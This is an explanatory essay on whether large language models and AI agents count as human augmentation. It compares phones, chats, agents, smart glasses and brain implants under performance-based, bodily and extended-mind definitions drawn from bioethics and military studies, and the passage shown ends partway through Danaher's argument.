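# Whether large language models count as human augmentation, and the range from phones to implants

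## The question and seven cases to test it on

Human augmentation, in its broadest sense, is any use of science or technology to improve what a person can do. Stimulant drugs, powered exoskeletons and brain implants are the usual examples. Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are harder to classify because they help people write, program and translate, often very well, but run in distant data centres and need not touch the user's body. Some people think a language model augments its user much as an implant or a drug might. Others think it is a tool like any other, and that having a good tool doesn't in itself make someone a more able person.

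The answer would apply to a large part of the world's population. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The number of people may be lower, because someone with two accounts can be counted twice, and so can someone who visits without logging in and then clears the browser's cookies, according to a footnote in a 2025 study by researchers affiliated with OpenAI, reported in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Microsoft measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI tool, which was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% a quarter earlier, as reported in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). That age group has somewhat over five billion people, so the share amounts to about a billion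 users. Use is very uneven, from 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates to an average of 16.2% across the global south.

### The phone and the chip

The disagreement shows up in an imaginary case where two people look up the same fact with Google, one on a phone and the other through a "Google chip" in her head. Both get the same answer. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013), a study of drugs and devices for soldiers, calls the phone a mere tool and the chip an enhancement.

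Their reason is that the chip is always on and nobody else can see it working. They write that the phone user is at best resourceful, while the chip user would seem knowledgeable, especially in an exam room where she is not supposed to have a computer. They make the same comparison with translation. A traveller with Google Translate on his phone is someone who can work a computer, while one with a translation chip could pass for fluent.

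This case depends mostly on how the chip user appears to other people. In a footnote, Lin and colleagues leave open whether she really knows more, or even understands the information she receives. They can do so because they treat enhancement as relational. On their view, a person is enhanced by comparison with a majority who are not, so other people's perceptions matter. Someone who thinks augmentation depends only on the person will find the unanswered question more troubling than they do.

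Put a language model in place of the search engine and the pair becomes the present dispute.

### Therapy and enhancement

Bioethicists mostly argue about a narrower notion, human enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines it in the standard sense as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. The word "biomedical" excludes electronic tools, even those that raise ethical problems of their own, so a language model on a phone is excluded by definition. "Augmentation" is a broader term, and whether it covers such a model remains an open question.

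The other limit in the definition is health. Taking corticosteroids for an allergy is therapy because it restores normal breathing. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is therapy for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. Lin and colleagues imagine a drug that gives an average person Einstein's IQ, which would be an enhancement for that person but therapy for Einstein after a brain injury. Whether a technology is an enhancement therefore depends on who uses it and for what.

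Where the line falls is harder to say, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways of drawing it:

- Treatment is whatever the health professions accept as their business, and enhancement is whatever they decline. The trouble is that professions change their minds, and are good at turning new problems into medical ones.
- Treatment brings a person back to the functioning typical of the species for someone of that age and sex, and within that range to the person's own baseline. Vaccines are awkward on this account, since they can lift resistance to disease above what is typical. Critics also ask whether powered wheelchairs ought to slow down and stop at the distance where walkers would tire.
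- Treatment responds to a diagnosable disease or disability, and enhancement works on healthy systems. Growth hormone for a child with a hormone deficiency is treatment, and the same hormone for a child with normal levels is enhancement.

The last account gives an odd result in a case that Lin and colleagues raise. Two eight-year-old boys are both shorter than 98% of their peers, one because of his genes and the other because of a glandular problem. The same injection would be enhancement for the first boy and therapy for the second, though they are the same height and may mind it equally. "Normal" is unclear in other ways too. Normal eyesight means 20/20 vision, which only about 35% of adults have without correction.

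Comparing a phone with an implant doesn't require settling any of this. The user in each of the seven cases below is a healthy adult, so the comparison excludes therapy.

### Capacity and performance

A performance is how well someone does a task on a particular occasion, using whatever is available. A capacity is an ability the person carries from one occasion to the next. This distinction is close to the contrast between the resourceful phone user and the knowledgeable chip user.

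Three scores on the same task make the difference measurable. Let *B* be the person's score before ever having the device, *A* the score with the device in use (assisted performance), and *R* the score after someone takes the device away (retained ability). Then:

- gain in performance = *A* − *B*
- gain in capacity = *R* − *B*

Suppose a traveller can translate 40 sentences out of 100 unaided and 95 with her phone. The phone raises her performance by 55, but her capacity is unchanged, because she can still translate only 40 when the battery dies. If she used the phone to study the language for a year, she might manage 60 without it, a gain in capacity of 20. If she stopped practising because the phone was always there, she might manage only 30 without it, and the phone would have raised her performance while lowering her capacity.

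Implants make the arithmetic harder to interpret. A traveller with a translation chip scores 95 everywhere, even in the exam room, and goes back to 40 only if a surgeon removes the chip or the connection fails. The dispute is over whether the chip counts as part of her. If it does, the 95 is her capacity, and if it doesn't, the 95 is a performance with constant assistance.

### Language models and agents

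A large language model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the values so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training on instructions, people's ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions makes the model respond usefully to requests. To produce an answer, software repeatedly runs the function, picks a next piece, and adds it to the text until the answer is complete.

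In a chat, a person types a question, reads the reply and decides what to ask next. Little happens between messages, and the person directs each step.

An AI agent uses the same kind of model in a loop. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as opening a web page or running a program. It carries them out, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, until the job is finished or something stops it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) describes agents as performing tasks on demand, evaluating their results and improving them without further help. In an example from OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*, the agent works from one prompt to turn customer research into a campaign brief, make the marketing material and adapt it for different countries.

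Some agents no longer wait for a prompt. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as always-on agents that keep making progress between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects it to apps such as email, and decides what it may do on its own. The dot works on its own cloud computer and returns results for review. Mediasat reports that a dot can also spot a change in a calendar or inbox that the user missed, and can pay for purchases, though the user has to confirm each payment.

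Chats and agents differ mainly in the person's share of the work. A chat user contributes between answers, while someone using an agent may contribute only at the start and the end. The boundary is blurring, since according to OpenAI the most powerful chat option in ChatGPT has been able to run several agents on parts of a task at once since October 2026.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Some are worn, such as a cap of electrodes on the scalp. Others are implanted on the surface of the brain or inside it. Implants get much clearer signals, but the surgery carries risks.

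Reading means picking up the electrical activity of nerve cells and working out what the person is trying to do. For example, a paralysed patient imagines moving a hand, electrodes record the pattern of activity, and a program trained on that patient's earlier recordings turns the pattern into cursor movements. Writing means delivering small currents that change how nerve cells fire. Deep brain stimulation, which doctors use to calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease, is an example.

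The difference matters a great deal for the chip in the example. An interface that only reads from the brain would let its owner send a question to a search engine without moving, but she would still have to see or hear the answer. To deliver the answer directly to her brain, the device would also have to write to it, and conveying a fact such as the capital of Mongolia would take a far more precise signal than calming a tremor does.

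### The seven cases

The cases run from an object almost everyone has owned to a change in the brain itself.

1. A paper notebook. It stores what its owner puts in it and does nothing else.

2. A smartphone with search. Unlike the notebook, it can supply things its owner never knew. The owner still has to pick out the right page and make sense of it.

3. A chat with a language model. The model composes an answer to the exact question, or drafts the letter. The person reads the result, judges it and asks again.

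4. An AI agent left to work alone for a day. The person sets a goal in the morning and looks at the result in the evening. In between, she may have been asleep or at the beach.

5. Smart glasses or an earbud through which a language model advises its wearer all day. The wearer does not have to stop and type, and the advice can arrive in the middle of a conversation. Several of the ingredients are already on sale: OpenAI lets people speak to ChatGPT while it uses their connected apps, and in October 2026 began letting dots send their owners text messages unprompted. This case also strains the line between phone and chip, because Lin and colleagues are willing to treat a worn device as internal enough if its user is rarely without it.

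6. An implant that only relays what a phone or language model offers. This is the Google chip, with a language model added. All the searching and composing happens elsewhere, and when the connection drops the owner is left with the brain she had before.

7. A drug, gene edit or implant that raises the brain's own capacity. Here the improvement is in remembering, concentrating or reasoning, and no outside source supplies the answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of a student who takes Ritalin or modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, to study more effectively. A pill wears off within a day, whereas a gene edit might last for life, so the case covers changes of very different durations.

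Some of these cases differ in only one important respect, which makes them useful to compare. The chat, the glasses and the relay implant can all use the same language model and differ only in how it connects to the person. The chat and the agent can be on the same laptop but differ in how much the person does. The relay implant and a memory implant might need similar surgery, but only the memory implant improves the brain's own abilities.

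### Three definitions

Three competing definitions of augmentation apply to these cases. On the performance definition, something augments a person if the person does better while using it, wherever it is located. On the bodily definition, it augments a person only if it changes or is built into the person's body or brain. On the extended-mind definition, a device outside the body augments a person when it works as part of that person's mind.

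The definitions can give different answers for the same device, such as a smartphone. On the performance definition, the phone augments its owner if she answers more questions correctly with it than without it. On the bodily definition it does not, because it stays in her pocket. On the extended-mind definition the answer depends on how she uses it, so the same model of phone might augment one owner and be a mere tool for another. Moving the phone's search engine into an implant changes the answer on the bodily definition but not on the performance definition, provided she answers just as many questions correctly.

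## Augmentation as better performance

Engineers, philosophers and military planners have all proposed versions of the performance definition, which depends only on whether a person does better with a device. They wrote them for different purposes, and the versions differ on whether a language model counts as augmentation.

### A clerk for every architect

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) is a report for the US Air Force by Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse. He wanted to find out how computers could help people who solve hard problems for a living. He defined augmenting the intellect as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it well enough for his purposes, and to find solutions. A person might understand or solve a problem faster or better, or make useful progress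 on one that had seemed out of reach.

His main illustration is an architect designing a building at a screen three feet across, with a computer called the "clerk". The architect enters walls and floors, and the clerk redraws the hillside. When the architect asks about glare, the clerk calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes all the design decisions, using information that would have taken him days to calculate.

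Engelbart sorted the means that already extend human abilities into four classes: artifacts, language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the whole system formed by a trained person and these means, and he attributed the amplified intelligence to that system. He did not plan to make people themselves cleverer, and he doubted that native intelligence was what held them back.

Engelbart also excluded "isolated clever tricks" that help only in particular situations. As an alternative, he imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. A writer who can copy instantly can put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, which makes it easier to keep more complicated notes and follow more complicated lines of thought. A small improvement in a basic skill like copying could therefore change all the more complex skills that depend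 on it. He recommended computer programming as the first job to augment.

### Inside and outside the head

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, count electronic tools as enhancement, which bioethicists usually do not. They define cognitive enhancement as the "amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" through improvements to "internal or external information processing systems". The internal system is the brain, and the external ones include pen and paper, calculators and personal computers. They rank the World Wide Web and e-mail among the most powerful cognitive enhancement software up to that time.

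Bostrom and Sandberg's purpose was to criticise regulation. They divide enhancements into conventional ones, such as education and external devices, and unconventional ones, such as drugs taken to improve thinking, gene therapy and neural implants. Societies accept the conventional kind and worry about the unconventional kind, and Bostrom and Sandberg think there is arguably no good justification for the difference. They suspect that much of the worry comes from newness and will fade with familiarity.

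Language models are external devices, which makes them conventional enhancements under this division. But they also have the features that Bostrom and Sandberg say make unconventional enhancements deserve special attention: they are new, sometimes controversial and potentially very powerful for their cost, and nobody has much accumulated wisdom about their effects.

### Six ways to see better

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a joint study by British and German military planners, examines how implants, drugs, gene editing and related technologies might affect armed forces by 2050. According to its disclaimer, it does not represent government policy. The planners found no agreed definition of augmentation, so they proposed "the application of science and technologies to temporarily or permanently improve human performance". This definition includes better sleep management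 and personalised diets.

They then split augmentation at what they call the limit of biological potential. Optimisation improves performance up to that limit without adding new capabilities. Enhancement takes performance past it, and can include abilities that humans don't naturally have, such as seeing in the dark. Their worked example is eyesight:

| Means of seeing better | Where it goes | How long it lasts | Class |
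| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glasses | On the face | While worn | Optimisation |
| Contact lenses | On the eye | While worn | Optimisation |
| Laser eye surgery | In the eye | Permanently | Optimisation |
| Binoculars | In the hands | While in use | Enhancement |
| Night vision goggles | On the head | While worn | Enhancement |
| Gene editing for better sight | In the body's cells | Potentially for life | Enhancement |

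The class depends entirely on the result, so invasiveness and sophistication make no difference. Laser eye surgery is in the same class as glasses because both usually bring a person's sight up to what it could naturally have been. Binoculars are in the same class as gene editing, even though they don't alter the body. They are also a much older technology than laser eye surgery. By the planners' reckoning, binoculars are nearly 200 years old and laser eye surgery is only about 35.

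The planners concede that binoculars and night vision goggles technically qualify as augmentation, and concentrate instead on new technologies "more closely integrated with the human body". That is a sensible way to keep the study manageable, but their definition doesn't mention closeness to the body. Other policy writing has a similar focus. The Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation*, a report on American policy, opens with the examples of brain-computer interfaces, genetic changes to endurance and wearable devices that work with the nervous system.

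The UK Ministry of Defence study similarly places artificial intelligence among the "linked technologies" that make augmentation more powerful, rather than under augmentation itself. But the study defines augmentation by improved human performance, so software that helps a commander make better decisions should qualify. The planners come close to conceding this in an annex, where they report no evidence so far that biomedical means can produce superhuman thinking but say that collaboration with AI "shows promise".

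### The seven cases

All seven cases can count as augmentation under the performance definition, provided the person does better with the device. They differ in how large the gain is, whether it goes past the biological limit, and how much of the performance is her own.

A notebook lets its owner repeat a long list she would otherwise forget. Up to a point this is optimisation, because an ordinary brain can do the same with training. Bostrom and Sandberg describe competitors at the World Memory Championships, nearly all of whom memorise items by imagining a walk through a building and leaving an object for each item along the way. A study found no systematic difference between their brain anatomy and other people's. But nobody could memorise a lifetime of notebooks word for word, so a large enough collection is an enhancement. A smartphone with search exceeds what training can achieve more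 easily, since no one could memorise even a small part of the web.

A chat with a language model augments its user on tasks where it improves her results. It makes her results worse when she accepts a wrong answer to a question she would have got right alone. If she speaks only English and the model translates a Mongolian letter for her, the gain is optimisation, because she could have learned to do this herself with years of study. Translating letters from fifty languages in one morning would be enhancement, since no person could do that unaided.

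The AI agent is harder to classify. Suppose it spends a day researching suppliers and produces a better comparison than its user could have written. The result has improved, but she did almost none of the work. Engelbart distinguished processes that happen entirely within a person, processes that happen entirely within an artifact, and composite processes, which combine the two. Writing a long memo with pencil and paper is composite, and so is a chat. Most of the agent's work happens within the artifact, including much of what Engelbart called the executive part of a job, which is choosing the next step. He would still treat the woman and her agent as one system, and that system has clearly become more capable. But his framework doesn't settle whether she herself has performed better.

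With smart glasses and the relay implant, how the device connects to the user matters only if it changes the result. It might, because advice that could save a deal during a negotiation would be too late an hour afterwards. The UK Ministry of Defence planners describe glasses and visors that overlay information on the wearer's view, with built-in AI suggesting what to do. If an implant delivered the same suggestions no faster and no more reliably than the glasses, the two would augment their owners equally, even though the implant required surgery.

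If augmentation means better performance, changes to the brain may rank last, although most people would readily call them augmentation. For remembering a shopping list, writing it down works better than taking a pill. Bostrom and Sandberg estimated in 2009 that most biomedical techniques improved performance by at most about 10 to 20% on typical tests, while memory techniques could improve specific memorisation tasks by 1,000% or more.

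These judgements all depend on which performance is measured and when. The UK Ministry of Defence study gives the example of body armour, which protects soldiers from gunshots but makes them slower and less aware of their surroundings. It also warns that an exoskeleton might worsen its wearer's balance after it is removed. Under the performance definition, the exoskeleton still augments its wearer despite this drawback, because only performance with the device counts.

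### Core capacities and narrow skills

Bostrom and Sandberg's definition also requires an enhancement to improve core cognitive capacities, not just one narrow skill or field of knowledge, which could exclude some of these devices. By cognition they mean the processes an organism uses to organise information, including perception, attention, understanding, memory and reasoning. A calculator does poorly on this condition because it helps with arithmetic but not with, for example, understanding a lease. Yet they list calculators among the hardware that amplifies cognitive abilities, so they can't be applying the condition very strictly.

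Given a lease, a general-purpose language model can find the clauses about repairs, explain them in everyday words, compare them with last year's version and work out who has to pay for the boiler. Those tasks draw on attention, understanding, memory and reasoning, and the same model can also help with a chemistry problem. In 2009 Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that external tools usually produced large gains on narrow tasks, while drugs produced modest gains on a wide range of tasks. A language model can produce large gains on a wide range. They also observed that people could hand storage and retrieval over to computers, but could not yet hand over, to the same extent, the knowledge and strategies that turn data into skilled thinking. People now hand over a good deal of that as well.

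A language model is general in a way that a calculator is not, because it can help with requests its developers never foresaw. Good working memory likewise helps with problems its owner has never met before. Covering many tasks is not enough to make something a general capacity. A box of a hundred gadgets covers a hundred tasks, but nobody would call it a core capacity, and it is useless for any task its gadgets don't cover.

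The condition also requires the capacity to be one "of the mind", which is harder to settle. Bostrom and Sandberg clearly don't mean the mind without its tools. On that reading, an external device could qualify only by training its user, and pen and paper would mostly fail. If they mean the mind working with its tools, a chat with a language model meets the condition about as well as any external device has. An agent is a weaker case, because they define cognition as guiding the organism's own behaviour, and the agent's reasoning mostly guides only the agent.

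### Hammers and language

One objection is that the performance definition is far too broad. A hammer improves a carpenter's performance, and language improves almost everything people do. If hammers, language and brain implants are all human augmentation, the term seems to have little use.

Engelbart would have readily accepted half of this. His list of augmentation means includes language, and he thought that anyone who functions well in a modern society is already considerably augmented. He compared such a person with someone who has the same senses, brain and muscles but grew up outside that society, and who couldn't drive through traffic or request a book from a library. The difference comes from concepts, tools, methods and training. Engelbart wanted a complete list because he was looking for parts of a system to redesign, so leaving out language would have been a mistake.

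Someone who wants to classify devices has more reason to narrow the definition. Requiring that augmentation improve a core capacity excludes the hammer, which helps with few tasks besides driving nails, but still includes language and writing. Bostrom and Sandberg accept this. They point out that literacy profoundly changes how the brain processes language, that governments impose it through compulsory schooling, and that people don't regard it as a problem. Requiring close integration with the body, as the military planners do in practice, excludes both the hammer and the binoculars. But it also gives up the idea that only the result matters, which was the reason for defining augmentation by performance.

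A better reply is to keep the broad definition and ask how much a device improves performance, on which tasks and for whom. Weight is a useful concept even though everything has some, because objects differ in how much they have. The claim that language models augment people is much less interesting by itself under this definition, since pencils augment people too. Anyone who thinks language models are a more important augmentation than pencils has to show it with measurements.

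### A baseline that moves

A different problem affects definitions that compare a person with what is normal. Erler and Müller use such a definition in *AI as IA*, a philosophical study of using AI to improve human thinking. Under their definition, a technology enhances someone if it improves her functioning beyond what is "normal," or gives her capabilities that "normal," non-enhanced humans don't have.

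Suppose the traveller who translates 40 sentences unaided and 95 with her phone is a typical adult. If she is the first to own such a phone, she is far beyond normal. Once nine adults in ten own one, 95 is the normal score, and the phone no longer takes her beyond normal, though it helps her as much as before. The normal score can also vary by country, because some countries have taken up generative AI much faster than others. The same user could therefore count as enhanced in one country but not in another.

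Literacy has already gone through this change. Reading was once a rare skill, but Bostrom and Sandberg note that people who can't read now stand out and miss many of the opportunities of modern life.

One way to stop the baseline from moving is to compare users with people who lack the technology, however few remain. The second half of Erler and Müller's definition does this, since it refers to non-enhanced humans. They count COVID-19 vaccines as enhancements because immunity to the virus was not part of the normal human condition, and on this interpretation the vaccines would still count if everyone had them. But it is hard to decide who is non-enhanced. If reading is an enhancement, the comparison should be with people who can't read, and if language is one, there is hardly anyone left to compare with.

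The limit of biological potential seems steadier because it doesn't change when people buy phones, though gene editing could change it. A child born with edited eyes might see exactly as well as her own biology allows, so her sight would be optimal but not beyond the limit. The UK Ministry of Defence study puts gene-edited sight beyond the limit, so its limit must be based on the biology of unedited people.

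The simplest fix is to compare each person with herself and measure her gain in performance, *A* − *B*. Her neighbours' phones don't affect either score. This works well for today's adults, most of whom learned to read, write and reason before language models were in common use. It won't work for a child who has always had one, because she has no earlier score. Her baseline would have to come from other people, such as similar children without one. So the objection is a good one against "beyond normal", but the performance definition still works for anyone whose earlier ability is on record.

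### Two tiers

Erler and Müller offer a compromise between people who call a language model an augmentation and people who call it a tool. Their broad category, intellectual augmentation, covers improvements in decision-making and mental performance generally. Enhancement, a narrower category within it, covers improvements that alter the person's own functioning.

They illustrate the difference with a calculator. It helps its user get a hard multiplication right, but arguably doesn't improve her mathematical ability, because it does the mathematics for her. The same could be true of what they call AI advisors, such as software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis, automated financial advice, and Siri. They suspect that the nearest-term uses of AI to improve decisions will be intellectual augmentation but not enhancement.

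The outer tier deliberately includes many ways of improving performance. Erler and Müller imagine two brain-computer interfaces for people who have trouble concentrating. One stimulates the brain to improve the user's focus, and the other only alerts her when her attention has wandered. Both count as intellectual augmentation because they help her concentrate.

Under this scheme, the notebook, phone, chat, agent and smart glasses would normally belong only to the outer tier. A drug or implant that lifted a healthy person's memory beyond the normal range would be an enhancement. The relay implant is a mixed case, because Erler and Müller regard controlling an external device by thought as a "supernormal" capacity. The owner's new way of sending a question could therefore count as an enhancement, but the language model still produces the answer, just as a calculator does the multiplication.

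This compromise is useful, but it doesn't settle the underlying disagreement. Bostrom and Sandberg say that calculators amplify cognitive abilities, while Erler and Müller treat the calculator as a tool that leaves those abilities unchanged. They disagree about whether a person's abilities include what she can do with a calculator. Erler and Müller acknowledge that their verdict could change if an outside device can form part of someone's mind.

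The tier can also depend on how someone uses the device. A proposed Socratic AI advisor would question its user about a moral problem and push her to reason it out herself. If she copies a verdict from a chat instead, her performance may improve while her own reasoning stays the same. If months of questioning leave her better at moral reasoning even without the machine, her functioning has changed, and if the change is large enough, the chat would have enhanced her. The change could even last longer than one from a drug, since, according to Bostrom and Sandberg, education and other conventional methods often change the brain more permanently than drugs do.

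## Augmentation as a change in the body

Education changes the brain, and months of argument with a chatbot may do so too. If augmentation is defined as a change in the body, the definition therefore needs a further criterion to distinguish an implant from a good teacher. Supporters of this definition usually distinguish them by how the change happens. A drug or an electrode acts on the body directly, while a teacher or a chatbot affects the brain only through the eyes and ears.

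### A definition from medicine

Discussions of enhancement usually start from a definition that the bioethicist Eric Juengst published in 1998, which Lin and colleagues adopt in their study of soldiers. Under this definition, an enhancement is a medical or biological intervention that aims to improve someone's performance, appearance or abilities beyond what good health requires. A phone does not count because giving someone a phone is neither a medical nor a biological intervention.

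Juengst himself may not have made that restriction. Döbler and Carbon (2023), in *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment*, list him among the writers who do not explicitly limit enhancement to particular methods, though they add that he was writing about bioethics and may have had biotechnology in mind. Without the restriction, the definition would include both phones and chips, because both improve what a healthy person can do.

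The restriction makes sense given the questions bioethicists were asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in November 2025, the debate grew out of practical disputes in health care over what doctors owe their patients, what insurance should pay for, and which research deserves priority. Health insurers are not expected to pay for ordinary tools such as notebooks. The eugenics movement of the 20th century, which tried to "breed better people", gave ethicists another reason to watch biological changes closely. Their standard examples are cosmetic surgery, drugs for athletes, drugs for memory and mood, and genetic changes that might lengthen life.

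The biomedical limit mostly divides labour by setting which cases ethicists study. It gives no reason to think that a language model can't augment anyone. To show that, defenders of the bodily definition need an argument about phones and chips.

### The argument for the chip

Lin and colleagues also worry that a broad definition would count nearly everything people make as enhancement, so they draw the line by comparing cases. They consider a soldier enhanced if a drug lets him run for days, but not if a vehicle carries him for days. Similarly, they count an implanted chip as enhancement but not a phone.

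They first consider, and quickly reject, the idea that enhancements are artificial and other improvements natural. Beaver dams are built, but they seem natural. If being built by humans is what makes a thing artificial, then books and running shoes make education and exercise artificial too.

They turn next to the difference between internal and external technology. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

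1. The chip is inside its user's body, and the phone is outside.
2. Being inside makes the chip always on, so its user can call on it at any moment.
3. Constant access gives her a new kind of advantage over people with ordinary tools.
4. That advantage makes the chip different in kind from a tool, so the chip is an enhancement and the phone is not.

The body matters here only because it secures constant access. *Ethics of Human Enhancement* (Allhoff, Lin and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report that Lin co-wrote, looks for a feature that is permanent or available on demand, and contrasts this with the access that gadgets give, since people lose phones, leave them behind and have them stolen. It says explicitly that it does not treat implanted versus external as the central distinction. It also suggests that a built-in tool might change its owner's sense of who she is, which would be a separate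 reason for the body to matter, but it doesn't develop this idea.

### Testing the steps

A woman might keep her phone with her at all times, even under her pillow at night, and never lose it. Although the phone is outside her body, her access to it is about as constant as that of the chip user, who also depends on a battery and a network. If constant access makes a device an enhancement, her phone is one, but her neighbour's is only a tool because he keeps leaving it in the car.

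She still has to take the phone out, type and look at it. Smart glasses remove most of that effort. Allhoff and colleagues say that glasses that double as a computer display and are comfortable enough to wear all day might plausibly be an enhancement. They say the same of clothes with built-in electronics, since people almost always wear clothes. Lin and colleagues class today's exoskeletons as tools because they are bulky, but think one as light as a shirt could be an enhancement.

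These concessions are sensible, but they make the boundary of augmentation depend on comfort instead of the skin. The 2009 report applies this test inconsistently. In one answer, strapping on night-vision binoculars counts as enhancement because they show more than any unaided eye could see. Two questions later, the report uses bulky night-vision goggles as an example of something people can't wear all day, unlike the glasses that might qualify.

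A cochlear implant complicates the second step because part of the device is outside the body and removable, like a phone. A surgeon places electrodes in the inner ear, but the microphone and sound processor usually sit outside the head, and a magnet holds the transmitter in place. Many wearers take the outer part off to sleep, and the implant then supplies no sound.

A pacemaker is inside the body and always on, so it passes the first two steps. It fails the third because it gives its owner no advantage over people with healthy hearts. Lin and colleagues would call it therapy and exclude it. The example shows that a bodily definition has to require some improvement, as well as a device that is built in and always on.

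Caffeine is a harder case for people who define augmentation as a change in the body. Lin and colleagues say that it might count as an enhancement when it sharpens the thinking of someone who could already think normally. The US Army has put caffeinated chewing gum in its rations, with each stick equal to a cup of strong coffee. Under a bodily definition, the gum can therefore be an augmentation while a language model that translates fifty languages is not. A defender can accept this on the grounds that the gum changes the soldier a little and the model doesn't change him at all. That position is coherent, but it doesn't depend on constant access, since caffeine wears off in hours and people are without coffee more often than they are without a phone.

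Lin and colleagues use two ideas. One is that a device is always available, which fits chips and glasses. The other is that something alters how the body works, which fits coffee and steroids. The two ideas differ for a relay implant that its owner has switched off, because it is still in her head but she can't look anything up with it. If being built in is enough, she is augmented by a device that does nothing. If the implant has to be working, she is augmented only while it is connected, as a phone user is under the performance definition. An improved memory doesn't raise this problem, because it needs no connection.

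The third step relies heavily on the exam example, in which people mistake the chip user for a savant. Her advantage there comes mostly from breaking a rule without anyone noticing, which a hidden earbud would also let her do. If the examiners let everyone use a phone, most of the chip's benefit would disappear, leaving only speed.

Speed can matter a lot, as in a negotiation, but it comes in degrees, and glasses might be as fast as the chip. Lin and colleagues write that closeness to the body can turn a difference in degree into a difference in kind, but they don't say how close a device must be.

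They themselves doubt the internal/external distinction, because it can't separate a patient with muscular dystrophy who takes steroids from an athlete who takes the same drug. The steroids are internal for both. So they make the difference between therapy and enhancement their main test, and keep the internal/external distinction as one of several secondary ones that may be "fuzzy" but still relevant. But the main test doesn't separate phones from chips, since neither is therapy for a healthy adult. They therefore have to rely on the fuzzy distinction alone in the case where they need it most.

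Allhoff and colleagues accept that if the distinction between tools and enhancements fails, every tool would count as an enhancement. They add that implants would then seem less alarming, since nobody sees a moral risk in owning a hammer, though particular uses of an implant could still be wrong.

### Two ways to tidy the definition

The bodily definition works better without the claim about constant access. Augmentation is then anything that improves a person by changing how the body or brain works, or by becoming a built-in part of either. This excludes the notebook, the phone, the chat, the agent and the smart glasses, however much they help. A drug or implant that improves memory is the clearest case of augmentation.

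The relay implant also counts, though this verdict is the hardest to defend, because the language model does the same work for the implant's owner as for someone with a phone. The surgery has in effect moved the keyboard and screen into the body.

One way to avoid this is to drop the words about built-in parts and count only changes to the body's own workings. The relay implant is then a tool in an unusual place, and only the changed brain counts as augmentation. This version is simple and easy to apply, but it excludes the Google chip, the example that made the bodily definition attractive.

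Döbler and Carbon instead use a looser definition, in which enhancement means adapting ourselves, rather than our surroundings, with technology that merges with its user. The merging can be physiological, as with a drug or an implant, or psychological, as when a tool comes to feel like part of oneself. Both kinds require the technology to be fairly close to the body. Smart glasses could qualify once the wearer stops noticing them, but an agent running in a data centre far from its user almost certainly could not. The drawback is that the same glasses might be an enhancement for one wearer and an irritation for another, so applying the definition requires finding out how each wearer experiences them.

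### Reasons that don't depend on performance

There are better reasons than access to care whether a device goes under the skin. Suppose that glasses and an implant raise a person's score by the same amount. Only the implant requires an operation, with a risk of bleeding and infection, and she would be foolish to ignore that risk.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a similar point with a story about a pharaoh, which Danaher retells in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*. To build a pyramid, the pharaoh can invest in drugs and robotic limbs for his workers, or in machines that cut and haul stone. Agar thinks the machines are obviously the better choice, because people only have to be able to operate them. Anything joined to a human body has to fit in with a delicate system that evolved over millions of years, and may have unpredicted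 side effects.

Lin and colleagues describe a case from 2002 in which the pilots of two American jets, returning from a ten-hour mission, dropped a bomb on Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four soldiers and wounding eight. The pilots said they were jittery from taking Dexedrine, an amphetamine, for so many hours. Whether or not the drug caused the mistake, a pilot can't turn off a drug already in his blood the way he can turn off a faulty instrument in mid-flight.

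Reversibility is a separate concern. Lin and colleagues ask whether armed forces should allow only reversible enhancements, whether they should undo them when a soldier leaves, and whether the soldier could refuse. These questions don't arise with binoculars, which the soldier can simply return. Removing a chip takes another operation, and a gene edit may be permanent. But changes inside the body aren't always harder to reverse than the effects of external devices. Coffee's effects mostly wear off by bedtime, while someone who stops navigating for herself because of her phone may not regain the skill just by switching the phone off.

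Implants also raise the issue of bodily integrity, the right to decide what happens to one's own body. An employer who asks a departing employee to return an implant, as she would a laptop, is asking her to have surgery. The same right protects her from having to accept the implant at all. Being made to accept one is a real worry for soldiers, who are used to following orders.

These are good reasons to regulate implants more strictly than phones, but they do little to show that only implants augment people. A surgeon who implants a device without consent wrongs the patient even if the device does nothing, so the wrong can't depend on augmentation. Someone can accept all these points and still hold that a language model makes its user more capable.

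### Danaher's case for the inside

Danaher argues that external moral enhancers warrant more wariness than internal ones, whereas most people who think the skin is an important boundary are warier of what goes under it. Moral enhancers are technologies that improve moral judgement or behaviour. An internal one acts directly on the neural systems behind moral emotions, reasoning and action, as a drug that increased empathy would. An external one changes something outside the brain that influences what a person decides. Examples would include an app that turned charitable giving into a game and the Pavlok, a device that gives its wearer electric shocks to break bad habits.

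His target is the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that location makes no moral difference in itself. Danaher agrees that there is no difference in principle, but expects several in practice, and borrows three from Levy's critics. They use memory as their example:

- Memory in the brain is dynamic. The act of remembering changes it, and it affects what a person notices and wants. A note on a phone stays as she wrote it.
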